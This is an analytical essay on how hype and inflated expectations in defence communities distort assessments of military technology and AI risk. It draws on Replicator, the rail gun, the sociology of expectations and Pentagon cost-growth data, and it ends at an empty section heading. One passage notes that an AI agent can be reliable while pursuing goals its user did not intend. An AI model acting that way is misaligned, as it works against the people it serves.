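# How Inflated Technology Expectations in Strategic Communities Distort AI Risk Assessment

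## What counts as an inflated expectation, and whose expectations matter

In August 2023 the US Department of Defense launched Replicator to offset the Chinese military's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. By the summer of 2025 it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

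Governments routinely plan their security around technology that does not yet exist. Their expectations of it affect how dangerous they consider a rival, where they spend money, which systems they deploy, and how carefully they handle those systems' hazards. These expectations can exceed what the evidence supports or fall short of it, and they now matter unusually for AI. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force, while Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that the systems in use today are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

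### The people who have to decide early

A strategic community consists of the officials, officers, analysts, funders, contractors and scholars who shape a state's security policy. Many of them can be optimistic about the same weapon at once, as they were about the electromagnetic rail gun, which launches projectiles with magnetic force instead of explosive propellant. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) quotes praise for it from a programme officer at the Office of Naval Research ("revolutionary leap"), a navy commander ("transformational") and a former vice president of the contractor BAE Systems ("game changing"). The US Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after spending about $500 million on it over fifteen years.

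The expectations that matter most are those of people who can move money, set doctrine or order a deployment, and of the analysts they listen to. A contractor's slogan has little effect on security policy until a programme manager, a budget office or a legislature acts on it. The field called the sociology of expectations studies how claims about future technology attract money and allies. Lin points out that an optimistic report may have the same effect on an institution whether or not the programme manager privately believes it, and that outsiders cannot know which is true.

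Most of these people must act before anyone can test the technology. The average major American weapon programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. An official who wants a new system in the late 2030s therefore has to choose it now. Budget rules also require the Pentagon to secure long-range funding before it fully understands a programme's business case, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Planners also cannot count on catching up once a war begins. Steckler argues that mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacing Chinese components with substitutes that do not yet exist, and that using the drones well would require new doctrine, training and supply chains. A rival's unfinished system is even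 harder to test, because nobody outside the rival's programme can run it.

Lin says in a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), that advocates of a new technology can gloss over its difficulties because it is, by definition, something they do not have yet.

However, some of the haste is a choice. Officials have to commit early, but they and Congress largely decide how much to commit at each stage. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. It contrasts the Pentagon with leading companies that reassess a product's business case at least every six months and hold back their largest sums until they have validated a basic version.

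### Inflated relative to the evidence of the time

An expectation is a statement or belief about what a future technology will do, when, and with what effect. Much talk about military technology leaves out the date and the effect. The research project behind *Busting Tech Hype*, a 2025 Harvard Kennedy School seminar, starts from the observation that people often accept labels such as "revolutionary" without rigorous analysis to support them. Without a date or measure, the claim that AI will transform war can't be proved wrong, unlike the claim that a department will field thousands of drones by August 2025.

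An inflated expectation, or hype, is one that went beyond the evidence available at the time. *Hyping emerging military technology* (2023), an article in *International Relations*, uses "hype" to mean excessive expectations about the near-term impact of emerging technologies. Lin considers optimism excessive when people ignore or play down information that would have moderated their claims. By this standard, the outcome is only a clue to whether an expectation was inflated, and the judgment depends on the information people had, or could have had, when they spoke.

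Replicator shows how much judgement this definition requires. DefenseScoop (2025) reported, citing several current and former officials, that deliveries in the hundreds fell short of the original goal of "multiple thousands" in 18 to 24 months. From the start, there was evidence both for and against that goal. In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's acquisition system could act on the proposed timelines only in very limited circumstances. But *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history by Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who launched Replicator, and Sherman, her speechwriter, describes a small team that checked beforehand whether sufficiently mature systems and funding were within reach. Hicks and Sherman do not know whether the initiative met its goal by the deadline, but they cite a former official who put deliveries by June 2025 in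 the hundreds, with thousands more on contract.

On that record, the technical part of the forecast looks defensible, but the budgetary part looks weaker. The plan assumed a regular appropriations process, yet Hicks and Sherman themselves report that by 2023 the department had spent a total of nearly five years on stopgap funding since 2011. Congress then passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and, for the first time, passed no regular defence budget for 2025. Some delay was foreseeable, though probably not on that scale.

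An unsound forecast can also come true. An official who approves a weapon based on an animated video has an inflated expectation, even if the weapon happens to be delivered.

Analysts can learn little about a forecast's quality from one result, so they look at many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about one in five will not happen, and those misses don't make the forecasts hype. Machines can be poorly calibrated too. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that a US Air Force general described in 2021. After a change of sensor and viewing angle, an experimental target-recognition program gave its confidence as 90 percent but was right about 25 percent of the time.

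A threat is a harm that some actor could inflict, and it depends on the actor's capabilities and intentions. Threat inflation means presenting a threat, usually a rival's capability, as greater than the evidence supports. Hype overlaps with threat inflation, and *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* compares the two, but people can also hype their own weapons. Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, a formula that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) borrows from safety engineering. Unlike a threat, a risk can come from an accident. Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, including, in the extreme case, that humans lose control of it.

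### Three links in every claim

A claim that a technology will give a state a military advantage usually contains three claims: the capability will arrive by the stated date, it will work in the field, and no countermeasure will cancel it. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Replicator had trouble meeting its date. The rail gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests, but it was impractical in the field because its barrels wore out quickly and ships had too little electrical power for it.

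MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads for widely separated targets, were built and worked, but American policymakers of the early 1970s assumed that nobody would match the underlying technology for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, on heavier missiles that could carry more warheads, and each side became able to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. Lin treats this as a case of the "fallacy of the last move", the mistaken belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage even though the adversary can respond.

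The probability of the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its links, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Some illustrative figures:

| Judgement | Arrives by the date | Works in the field | No countermeasure cancels it | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Every link at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Only the arrival date overrated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
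| Countermeasures forgotten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for each of three links and an analyst uses 0.9, each estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5, and their product is too high by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. No single 0.9 looks unreasonable, so a reviewer who checks the links one at a time may accept them all. Leaving out a link, as in the fallacy of the last move, has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1.

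Multiplying probabilities can also make an estimate too low. An analyst who assigns 0.6 to each of three links when the evidence supports 0.9 will report a 22 percent chance instead of 73 percent. Splitting a claim into more links also lowers the product, even when each probability is high. Ten links at 0.9 give 0.35. The links are often related, since a programme with good engineers is more likely both to deliver on time and to deliver something that works. Multiplying as if they were independent then gives too low a figure.

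### Capability and reliability

Judging whether an AI system works in the field requires distinguishing capability from reliability. Capability is what the system can do at its best, while reliability is how dependably it does what people want in real conditions.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts at a task. In five independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, but the probability that it succeeds all five times is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. A developer who can choose the best of five runs will therefore almost always have a success to demonstrate, even though a unit that needs the system to work every time would usually see it fail at least once over the same number of attempts.

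Rabanser and colleagues measured the gap between capability and reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on one benchmark of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and injected technical faults. Their overall score combines consistency across runs, robustness to such changes, and predictability, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. They reported safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of rapid capability gains, overall reliability improved only moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, although calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke rules much less often. Two civilian benchmarks are a narrow base for judging military systems, but they are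 enough to show that reliability does not automatically follow from capability.

A 2025 military experiment provides similar evidence. AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, a 400-fold difference in rate. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as neglecting the right sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and in an earlier round, by the Air Force's account, AI sped up planning sevenfold with no more mistakes than humans made. The later result is therefore weak evidence about a finished system, but good evidence that speed and soundness need separate tests.

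### Why hype can raise and lower risk estimates at once

An official who hears only the 400-fold figure can overestimate the danger from a rival with similar tools, because they imagine the rival producing sound plans hundreds of times faster. The same official can also trust their own forces' plans too much and underestimate the risk of accidents.

In general, overrating AI's capability makes rivals and misuse seem more dangerous, because both dangers depend on what AI enables hostile people to do. Overrating its reliability makes accidents and misalignment seem less dangerous, because both depend on how often AI departs from what people want. People who are enthusiastic about AI tend to hold both beliefs, so their enthusiasm can raise some of their risk estimates while lowering others.

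These errors can distort decisions even when they leave the total expected loss unchanged. Suppose the evidence supports an expected loss of 10 units from rivals and 10 from accidents, but someone with inflated beliefs estimates 15 and 5. The total is still 20, so checking only the total would not reveal the errors. Yet an official who believes these estimates has more reason to deploy quickly and less reason to test.

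There are exceptions. Overrating one's own defences can make a rival look less dangerous, and overrating the reliability of a rival's weapons makes that rival look more dangerous. It matters whose system a claim is about, particularly because expectations about military technology reflect hopes that one's own systems will perform well, as Tracy observes in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*. Believing that very capable AI is close can also raise estimates of alignment risk, because a more capable system could do more harm if its aims were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend, so an official could measure reliability correctly and still underrate alignment risk.

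### Underestimation is an equal error

Expectations that are lower than the evidence supports distort risk assessment just as much as inflated ones. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The forecast counts as too low only if the evidence available at the time supported a higher figure, and hype should be judged by the same standard. An analyst who underrates capability will understate the danger from rivals and misuse, and one who underrates reliability may keep a useful system out of service. According to Lin, too much optimism draws effort away from improvements that would help in the near term, while too much pessimism leaves a military unable to adapt when conflict changes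 faster than it expected.

Overestimating a technology can also lead people to underestimate it later. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) warned in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* that if expectations of military AI were set too high, the inevitable setbacks could turn the United States away from a technology that still had much to offer.

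## How promises about a technology become commitments

A forecast about a weapon or an AI system changes a state's security only when people act on it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how people come to act on forecasts, and mostly set aside whether the forecasts will come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe this approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They examine how people use claims about the future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present.

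Most of the early cases came from civilian fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. Like weapon programmes, these fields need investment long before anyone can show that the technology works.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people convert promises into requirements at several connected levels, up to a whole culture, as in the worldwide race for high-definition television. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this as a promise-requirement cycle, in which people accept a promise, turn it into a target and then have to pursue it.

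Brown and Michael's main case, transplanting animal organs into people, shows how a promise becomes a commitment. It began as a loose claim in the early 1990s, when new methods of gene transfer revived the old idea that pigs carrying some human genetic markers might supply organs that a patient's immune system would accept. One leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996.

The technology then attracted money and allies. A researcher recalled that a large pharmaceutical company saw a market for drugs that suppress the immune system, and that "a lot of money went in". Kidney patients' associations also pushed hard for the technology.

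The claim then became a target. According to Borup and Konrad, people derive specific functions from a vague promise, and these functions define a "protected space" of funding and research projects. For animal organs, the target was to overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a graft. A government regulator remembered thinking that everything after that would be "plain sailing". The promise also influenced who sat on the regulatory committee. It included a transplant surgeon because members expected whole organs, but no neurologists, although animal cells might also have had uses in the brain.

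By the time researchers met further immune barriers, many people had staked something on success. Brown and Michael observe that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in share values and move on to the next speculative field, while investors, patients and policymakers usually bear the burden of longer-term failure. In defence, that burden might fall on a unit that gave up its older equipment, or on an official who defended the programme before a legislature.

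Officials who would lose something by stopping a project will continue it at lower odds of success. Suppose a working system would be worth 100 units and finishing it would cost another 40. If an official would lose nothing by stopping, he or she should continue only when the probability of success is above 0.4. If the official would lose 30 units in reputation and broken agreements, the threshold falls to (40 − 30)/100, or 0.1. Some of those 30 units may be real losses to the state, such as the break-up of a skilled workforce. But if they are only the official's embarrassment, the state will keep paying for a project it should drop.

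The cycle can also do good. Borup and Konrad note that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between the promise and the technical work, though not always. A vague promise gives engineers something to specify, test and revise. A dated target like Replicator's also lets outsiders see when a requirement goes beyond the evidence. Military AI went through an early version of the cycle in the 1980s, with the US Strategic Computing programme.

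### How a false expectation can have real effects

Sociologists call expectations "performative", a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that perform an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) adopts the view from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) that hype is performative because it influences what people do now, such as investing because they expect returns. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology appear necessary and coordinate many people's expectations.

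A performative expectation need not come true, and the one that led to the committee without neurologists did not. Sceptical forecasts have effects too. Brown and Michael quote a biotechnology researcher who told them that stem cells would hit the same "brick walls" as animal organs, and they point out that such a statement helps to hold the new field back. An unduly low expectation can therefore deprive a technology of the support that would have proved the expectation wrong.

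Sometimes a promise about a technology improves its own chances of coming true by attracting funding. Suppose a drone-control system has a 20 percent chance of working by 2032 on its present budget and a 50 percent chance with a large new programme. A forecast of 50 percent is sound if it is based on the new programme but inflated if it is based on the present budget. Forecasts about a state's own technology are therefore hard to judge unless forecasters specify what funding they assume.

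Beliefs about a rival's technology work differently. American officials who expect a Chinese system to succeed don't directly help Chinese engineers build it, but they may fund an American counterpart. If the Chinese system fails, the American one will still exist, and China may respond to it.

### Who doubts, and who is sure

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that confidence in a technology is highest among people at a middle distance from it. As Brown and Michael summarise it, the people who produce knowledge about the technology are uncertain because they have seen in the laboratory how much can go wrong. Those who use that knowledge are more certain because they receive the results without most of the difficulties. Uncertainty is also high among outsiders and competitors, who may object on moral, economic or political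 grounds or favour another technology.

The users of a technology are less uncertain about it than both the people closer to the research and the people further away. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, they sit in a dip that MacKenzie named the certainty trough. With missiles, the users would be the officers and officials who planned around accuracy figures that other people had produced.

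Policy staff who rely on AI developers' briefings are in a similar position, since they use knowledge that others produce and many have already committed themselves to a programme. But they rarely receive that knowledge directly from a cautious researcher. Brown and Michael add to MacKenzie's model that the same scientist can express doubt as a researcher and great confidence as an entrepreneur seeking investment.

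*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) reports the views of 25 AI specialists in Britain. They said hype could harm their research by raising expectations they could not meet, yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. A developer who briefs a ministry in the hope of a contract has the same incentive to exaggerate, so the ministry's staff may hear a more confident account than the engineers give one another.

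Some evidence goes against a simple version of MacKenzie's certainty trough. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 newspaper articles about AI, and of the 35 that quoted politicians or government sources, 63 percent stressed AI's drawbacks and only 14 percent its benefits. Those sources may not resemble defence staff who have already adopted a system, and a politician proposing new rules is arguably an outsider in MacKenzie's sense. But an analyst who assigns people to groups after hearing their opinions can make any result fit the trough, so a fair test would have to sort people by their jobs first.

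Greater doubt does not make a forecast more accurate either. The researcher who was sceptical of stem cells also thought that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death", but regulators have since approved several gene therapies. AI developers may likewise have unpublished results that justify more confidence than outsiders have. Policy staff would do better to ask the engineers who run the tests about failures as well as successes than to discount every confident briefing.

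### Hype among states

*Hyping emerging military technology* brings the study of hype into international relations. Scholars of war had occasionally noticed hype, but according to the article they had done little to define it, explain it or study its effect on military innovation. The article limits hype to expectations about near-term impact, so an official could be right that autonomous weapons will dominate war in 2045 and still be hyping them by planning for that to happen by 2028.

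The article examines how hype affects which military technologies a state pursues, and it stresses that people acting on the state's behalf make that choice. Because war is always possible, a state that passes over a decisive weapon could lose one, while a state that backs a failure loses money. Officials therefore have good reason to fund some technologies that will probably fail, and advocates have good reason to describe their own technology as decisive, which suggests one cause of hype. So spending on an unlikely technology is not in itself a sign of inflated expectations, since an official may give a project a 5 percent chance of success and fund it as insurance.

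Dominika Kunertova, who presented the Harvard Kennedy School seminar, studies hype as a deliberate foreign policy strategy. She theorizes that some capabilities become "press-released" weapons or "status-faking" instruments, which may then contribute to a "technology-driven security spiral". A Chinese military parade in September 2025 shows why this is plausible. China drove YJ-17 hypersonic anti-ship missiles past Tiananmen Square, and foreign observers could see that China wanted to display the missiles but learned little about whether the missiles could hit a moving ship.

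The project, as presented in 2025, proposed a theory that still had to be developed, so the idea that hype is deliberate remains a hypothesis. It is also hard to prove, because a government can benefit from an exaggerated claim that its officials believed. A researcher would need records showing that the officials knew the claim was exaggerated.

*National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, finds a mixture of belief and calculation in how policymakers talk about AI. It compares civil AI strategies and papers on autonomous weapons from the United States, China, France and Germany, though not every part covers all four countries. Bareis calls policymakers both "victims and perpetrators" of AI hype. They absorb stories about AI from industry and popular culture, then proclaim an international race and commit public money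 to it. In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, a government that announces a race has set itself a target that it will find awkward to abandon.

A definition that overstates what a technology must be able to do can also leave existing versions of it unregulated. In 2018, during talks on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention, Germany proposed that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can "learn and develop self-awareness". Whatever Germany's motive, a ban using that definition would have covered no weapon then in service. Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", and member states could not agree whether autonomous weapons already existed. Bareis attributes the confusion partly to poor understanding of AI and partly to the states' economic and strategic aims.

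Bareis's material consists of documents that governments chose to publish, so it is good evidence of how states present AI but weaker evidence of what their officials believe in private.

### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known account of how expectations change is the "hype cycle", which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this account, a breakthrough triggers publicity, expectations rise to an inflated peak and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and the technology later climbs to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner is what Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call a promissory organisation, one that produces and sells knowledge about the future.

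The hype cycle works poorly as a general law. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that did slump never recovered. Vicsek and colleagues cite research that found several rounds of hype and disappointment in one field, or rival stories about a technology circulating at the same time. Galanos argues that hype about AI moves from one social group to another instead of fading, and that AI applications kept developing even during the so-called AI winters, when funding and trust fell.

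The reasoning behind such curves can also be circular. Brown and Michael point out that people infer that a technology is young because expectations are high, then infer that expectations are too high because the technology is young. Without a separate measure of progress, such as test results, they learn nothing about the technology from its place on the curve.

A defence planner who trusts the curve may keep funding a failed technology because they expect the final plateau, or ignore a technology that is about to improve because they expect a slump. Press coverage of AI shows how easily a planner could have made the second mistake. Coverage in three leading US newspapers rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined, and a few commentators suggested that a new AI winter was beginning. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, coverage rose far above its 2019 peak.

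### What three newspapers printed before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, in the middle of that dip, in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Three trained coders recorded whether each article stressed benefits or costs, whether it used the language of hype or disappointment, and whom it quoted.

The coverage was more cautious than theories of pervasive hype predict. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of articles and costs in 37 percent, but more than half mentioned technical shortcomings. Most articles used neither hype nor disappointment language, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype was often confined to one or two sentences connected to people with a stake in the product.

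When journalists quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent of articles stressed benefits, compared with 46 percent when they also quoted other people and 12 percent when they quoted no invested source. "Invested" sources include university researchers describing their own systems.

These figures do not prove that sources change a journalist's view, because reporters naturally call the company when covering a product launch and critics when covering a dispute over surveillance. Even so, a ministry that learns about a system only from its developer resembles the newspapers in the first group. It could easily check whether a second source would change its assessment.

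The study is a limited test of hype. It covers a single year and three elite newspapers, but defence officials also draw on classified reports, contractors and one another. It also defines hype by enthusiastic language and rising media attention, although an article's tone doesn't show whether its claims go beyond the evidence.

Caution did not guarantee accuracy either. In June 2022, a *Wall Street Journal* article reported researchers saying it was time to "reset expectations" of AI. ChatGPT was released five months later. Complaints that year about erratic systems described their reliability fairly but were a poor guide to future capability.

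### Whether the theory could be wrong

A critic can object that the sociology of expectations cannot help an official decide which technology to fund, because it explains success and failure equally well. Promises can explain a success because they attracted the resources that built the technology, and a failure because they carried it further than the evidence justified. Brown and Michael also allow for cases where the materials are hard to work with or the promises do not impress the public.

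Some current work makes the problem worse. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Bareis and two other members of a group that studies hype. Bareis argued that criticising a sensational claim also gives it attention and can feed the hype. That may be true, but if praise and criticism both count as causes of hype, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea. Another member, the journalist Marché Arends, said that one of the harmful stories the press repeats is that AI smarter than everyone is inevitable. Showing who profits from this belief cannot settle whether such AI is coming, because that is a question about the technology.

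The best reply to the critic is that the theory is about commitments and does not predict technical success. It does make other predictions that can be tested. It predicts that users of a technology will express less doubt than the people who test it, and that vague promises will reappear later as specific requirements in budgets and contracts. It also predicts that, of two technologies with similar test results, the one with more persuasive advocates will attract more money, and its backers will be slower to drop it when results disappoint.

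The evidence so far is only a weak test of these predictions. Researchers tend to choose cases in which expectations visibly rose and fell, and Brown and Michael say they chose to study animal organs partly for this reason. They also rely heavily on people's memories, though they warn that people revise their memories of old expectations to fit what happened. One surgeon they interviewed admitted to "being wise after the event".

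A stronger test would record forecasts when people make them and compare heavily promoted technologies with neglected ones. The neglected ones matter because promotion is a poor guide to importance. Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts from 2000 onwards and found that they omitted most of the period's important technologies in the early stages of adoption.

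## Why defence institutions overstate new technology

Weapon programmes are a fairer test of optimism than cases that researchers pick for their rise and fall in expectations. The Pentagon records a cost estimate at the start of each major programme and later reports the actual cost. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2022) compares the two for 156 American programmes that began between the 1965 and 2009 budget years and ran to completion. The table shows how far the average unit cost rose above the estimate, adjusted for inflation and changes in the number bought.

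| Budget cycle | Programmes that began when money was tight | Programmes that began when money was ample |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

Schedules slip too. In its 2026 assessment of 104 of the costliest programmes, GAO took their persistent delays as a sign of "overly optimistic time frames" (Army Times, 2026). Cost and delivery dates are only part of what advocates promise, and a weapon that arrives on budget can still disappoint in war. But officials put cost and schedule forecasts in writing, so others can check them later.

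In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, traces excessive optimism to psychology, culture and organisation. The cost figures help to weigh these causes, because competition for money should distort estimates most when budgets are tight, while a habit of mind should distort them regardless of budget.

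### Habits of mind

People who commit the planning fallacy build a schedule from the best case for their own project and ignore how similar projects went. Lin's hypothetical example is a team that expects to deploy a $175 billion missile defence of the continental United States in three years, although earlier programmes went billions of dollars over budget and some delivered nothing.

In motivated reasoning, people do look at the evidence but apply two standards to it. They ask whether they can believe a welcome result, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. The developers of a laser weapon might credit its early hits to their own skill and blame its misses on the weather. More analysis does not necessarily help, because a clever analyst can find more reasons to dismiss the misses.

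Even people with no stake in a weapon can become too optimistic about it because they want closure, meaning a firm answer that ends deliberation. People who strongly want closure seize on early information and then resist revising their view. Lin points out that early information about a weapon is usually favourable, because a programme rarely starts without some encouraging result.

Large systems make these problems worse. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Lin says that nobody, including the manager, fully understands a big programme. People have to reason about a simplified version, and some of the details they leave out later turn out to matter.

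Lin takes these mechanisms from general research on judgement and illustrates them mostly with invented cases, so the article shows how they could affect a weapon programme but not how much they do. In McNicol's figures, average cost growth was 18 and 2 percent in two successive cycles when budgets were ample, and 46 and 37 percent when they were tight. Planners had the same habits of mind throughout, so those habits alone can't easily explain the higher figures.

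### The can-do ethos

Americans remember the Second World War partly as a victory for radar and the atomic bomb. Radar gave early warning of enemy aircraft and ships, and many people believe that the atomic bombings directly caused Japan's surrender. Scholars dispute how much either technology contributed, especially the bomb, but Lin argues that the popular account encourages faith in technology as the decisive force in war. That account also leaves out Germany's V-2 missile and Me-262 jet fighter, which far outperformed ordinary weapons but arrived late and drew resources away from conventional arms that would have helped Germany more.

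The US military also has a "can-do" ethos of putting the mission first and never accepting defeat. Officers who hold to it may find it hard to tell a superior that a task is impossible. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Lin recalls generals who wondered why a single satellite in low orbit could not watch one place permanently. Lin also describes planners who keep adding sensors in pursuit of perfect knowledge of the battlefield. Using made-up numbers, Lin supposes that adding two sensors would quadruple the time needed to combine the data. Adding ten would then multiply it by about 1,000, which next year's faster computers could not offset.

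The Army's Future Combat Systems programme is an example of this ethos. In the early 2000s the Army set out to equip its brigades with lighter vehicles, robots, drones, sensors and precision weapons, connected by an advanced wireless network. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. According to Lin, RAND found a belief within the programme that managers had to stay positive to keep people motivated and should not dwell on problems. Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, expressed a similar attitude.

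Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ended the Future Combat Systems programme in 2009. Lin puts the spending at at least $19 billion, while the Lexington Institute, a think tank friendly to the defence industry, gives $19.9 billion including termination fees. Gates said the programme could not cope with emerging threats such as improvised bombs. The Lexington Institute says the programme never fielded a usable weapon, although some of its work continued in later programmes.

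RAND's finding helps to explain why bad news travelled slowly. It is weaker evidence that optimism caused the failure, because successful programmes also have optimistic managers. Lin considers this optimism a powerful asset of the American military, and says that troops often do the right thing despite what comes down from Washington. Optimism does most harm when it shapes the written estimate. A manager can encourage a team and still report a realistic delivery date.

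### Competition for money

A programme manager's first concern is the programme's survival, since a weapon can't prove its worth if Congress or the Pentagon ends it early. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Lin argues that managers have little reason to be candid about problems while other programmes compete for the same money. "Nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems," Lin says. The services also compete with each other. Advocates therefore call their proposals transformational, because few people would fund a small improvement.

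McNicol, who has overseen reviews of weapon cost estimates at the Pentagon, describes how managers can lower them. In the year or so before approval, a manager can't easily change what a weapon must do but has a good deal of control over the assumptions behind its estimated cost. The manager can assume that an aircraft will weigh less, that the factory will build more each year than future budgets are likely to cover, or that computer-aided design will bring large savings. These assumptions don't make the weapon cheaper, and the costs they leave out appear once the programme is under way.

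Senior officials can reject very optimistic cost estimates but seldom do, even though the main review takes about six months and involves hundreds of people. An earlier study by McNicol and colleagues found adequate records for 25 programmes. Cost came up as an issue in eight, and the deciding official changed the programme or its estimate in at most three. McNicol's explanation is that when the military's missions outgrow its funds, officials have to delay, cancel or shrink some programmes, and accepting a few very optimistic estimates can look like a reasonable way to avoid this. Lin cites a similar argument by the political scientist Kendrick Kuo that innovation is riskiest when a state's security commitments exceed its resources.

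McNicol's statistical model gives this account some support. After allowing for changes in acquisition policy and for the years each programme later spent in good and bad budget conditions, it puts cost growth about 23 percentage points lower for programmes that began when budgets were ample and about 16 points lower for high-priority programmes. Both results fit the theory, because a manager who is sure of funding has less reason to set the estimate too low. But each would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if there were no real effect, and the model explains only a quarter of the variation in cost growth. Bad starting estimates are also only part of the problem. McNicol attributes about 55 percent of the cost growth in tight budget periods to them and a little over a third to later changes in what the weapon had to do.

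Honest mistakes could also explain part of the gap. Suppose five programmes would each cost 100 units, and honest estimators put them at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130. If the ministry funds all five, the errors cancel out. If it can afford only two and picks the lowest estimates, those programmes will overrun by about 30 percent on average, even though nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. McNicol argues that ordinary uncertainty can't account for the overruns of the tight years, because officials used the same methods and reviews in the ample years and their estimates were much more accurate. That does not rule out stronger selection of low estimates in the tight years. Researchers would need the estimates for programmes that were not funded to separate this effect from deliberate underestimation.

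The averages may also understate the problem because they cover only completed programmes. The Pentagon cancelled nearly a fifth of the programmes it approved in this period before they reached production.

### Sincere optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of a forecast to win approval or money. A manager who believes a weapon will cost 150 units but writes down 100 is doing this, while one who honestly expects 100 is only mistaken. Managers fall between the two when they need the figure to be 100 and have reasoned themselves into believing it.

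All three submit the same document, and outsiders can't see what each of them privately expects. Outsiders also have no fixed standard to compare the document with. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon tried to define a realistic cost estimate as one that was as likely to be too high as too low, but according to McNicol this couldn't be done with the time and resources available. "Realistic" therefore remained a matter of informed judgement, and a manager accused of skewing an estimate can usually reply that experts differ.

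In 1966, Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, told Congress that all the major engineering problems of the Army's planned missile defence "have been solved". The United States eventually put one site into operation, in 1975, but closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. Resor's motive is hard to judge, because the Army stood to receive the money but he may also have been repeating what its engineers sincerely believed.

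A large gap between two cost estimates does not prove bad faith. In December 2025 President Trump announced a class of battleships that would carry rail guns, four years after the Navy gave up developing them. The Navy estimated that each ship would cost $10.4 billion. In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office put the average at $18.3 billion, about three-quarters more. But Roza (2026) explains in *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* that the Navy's figure left out nuclear propulsion, which was added to the design later. The budget office also assumed that shipbuilding costs would rise faster than general inflation.

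McNicol's comparison of tight and ample budget years suggests that innocent error is not the whole explanation, but it cannot distinguish lying from motivated reasoning, since the need for money encourages both. Internal records, such as a second, higher estimate that the programme office used for its own planning, would be better evidence. The distinction affects which remedies could work, because better information about past programmes may correct a manager who is mistaken but won't change the figures of one who already knows the truth.

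### The fallacy of the last move

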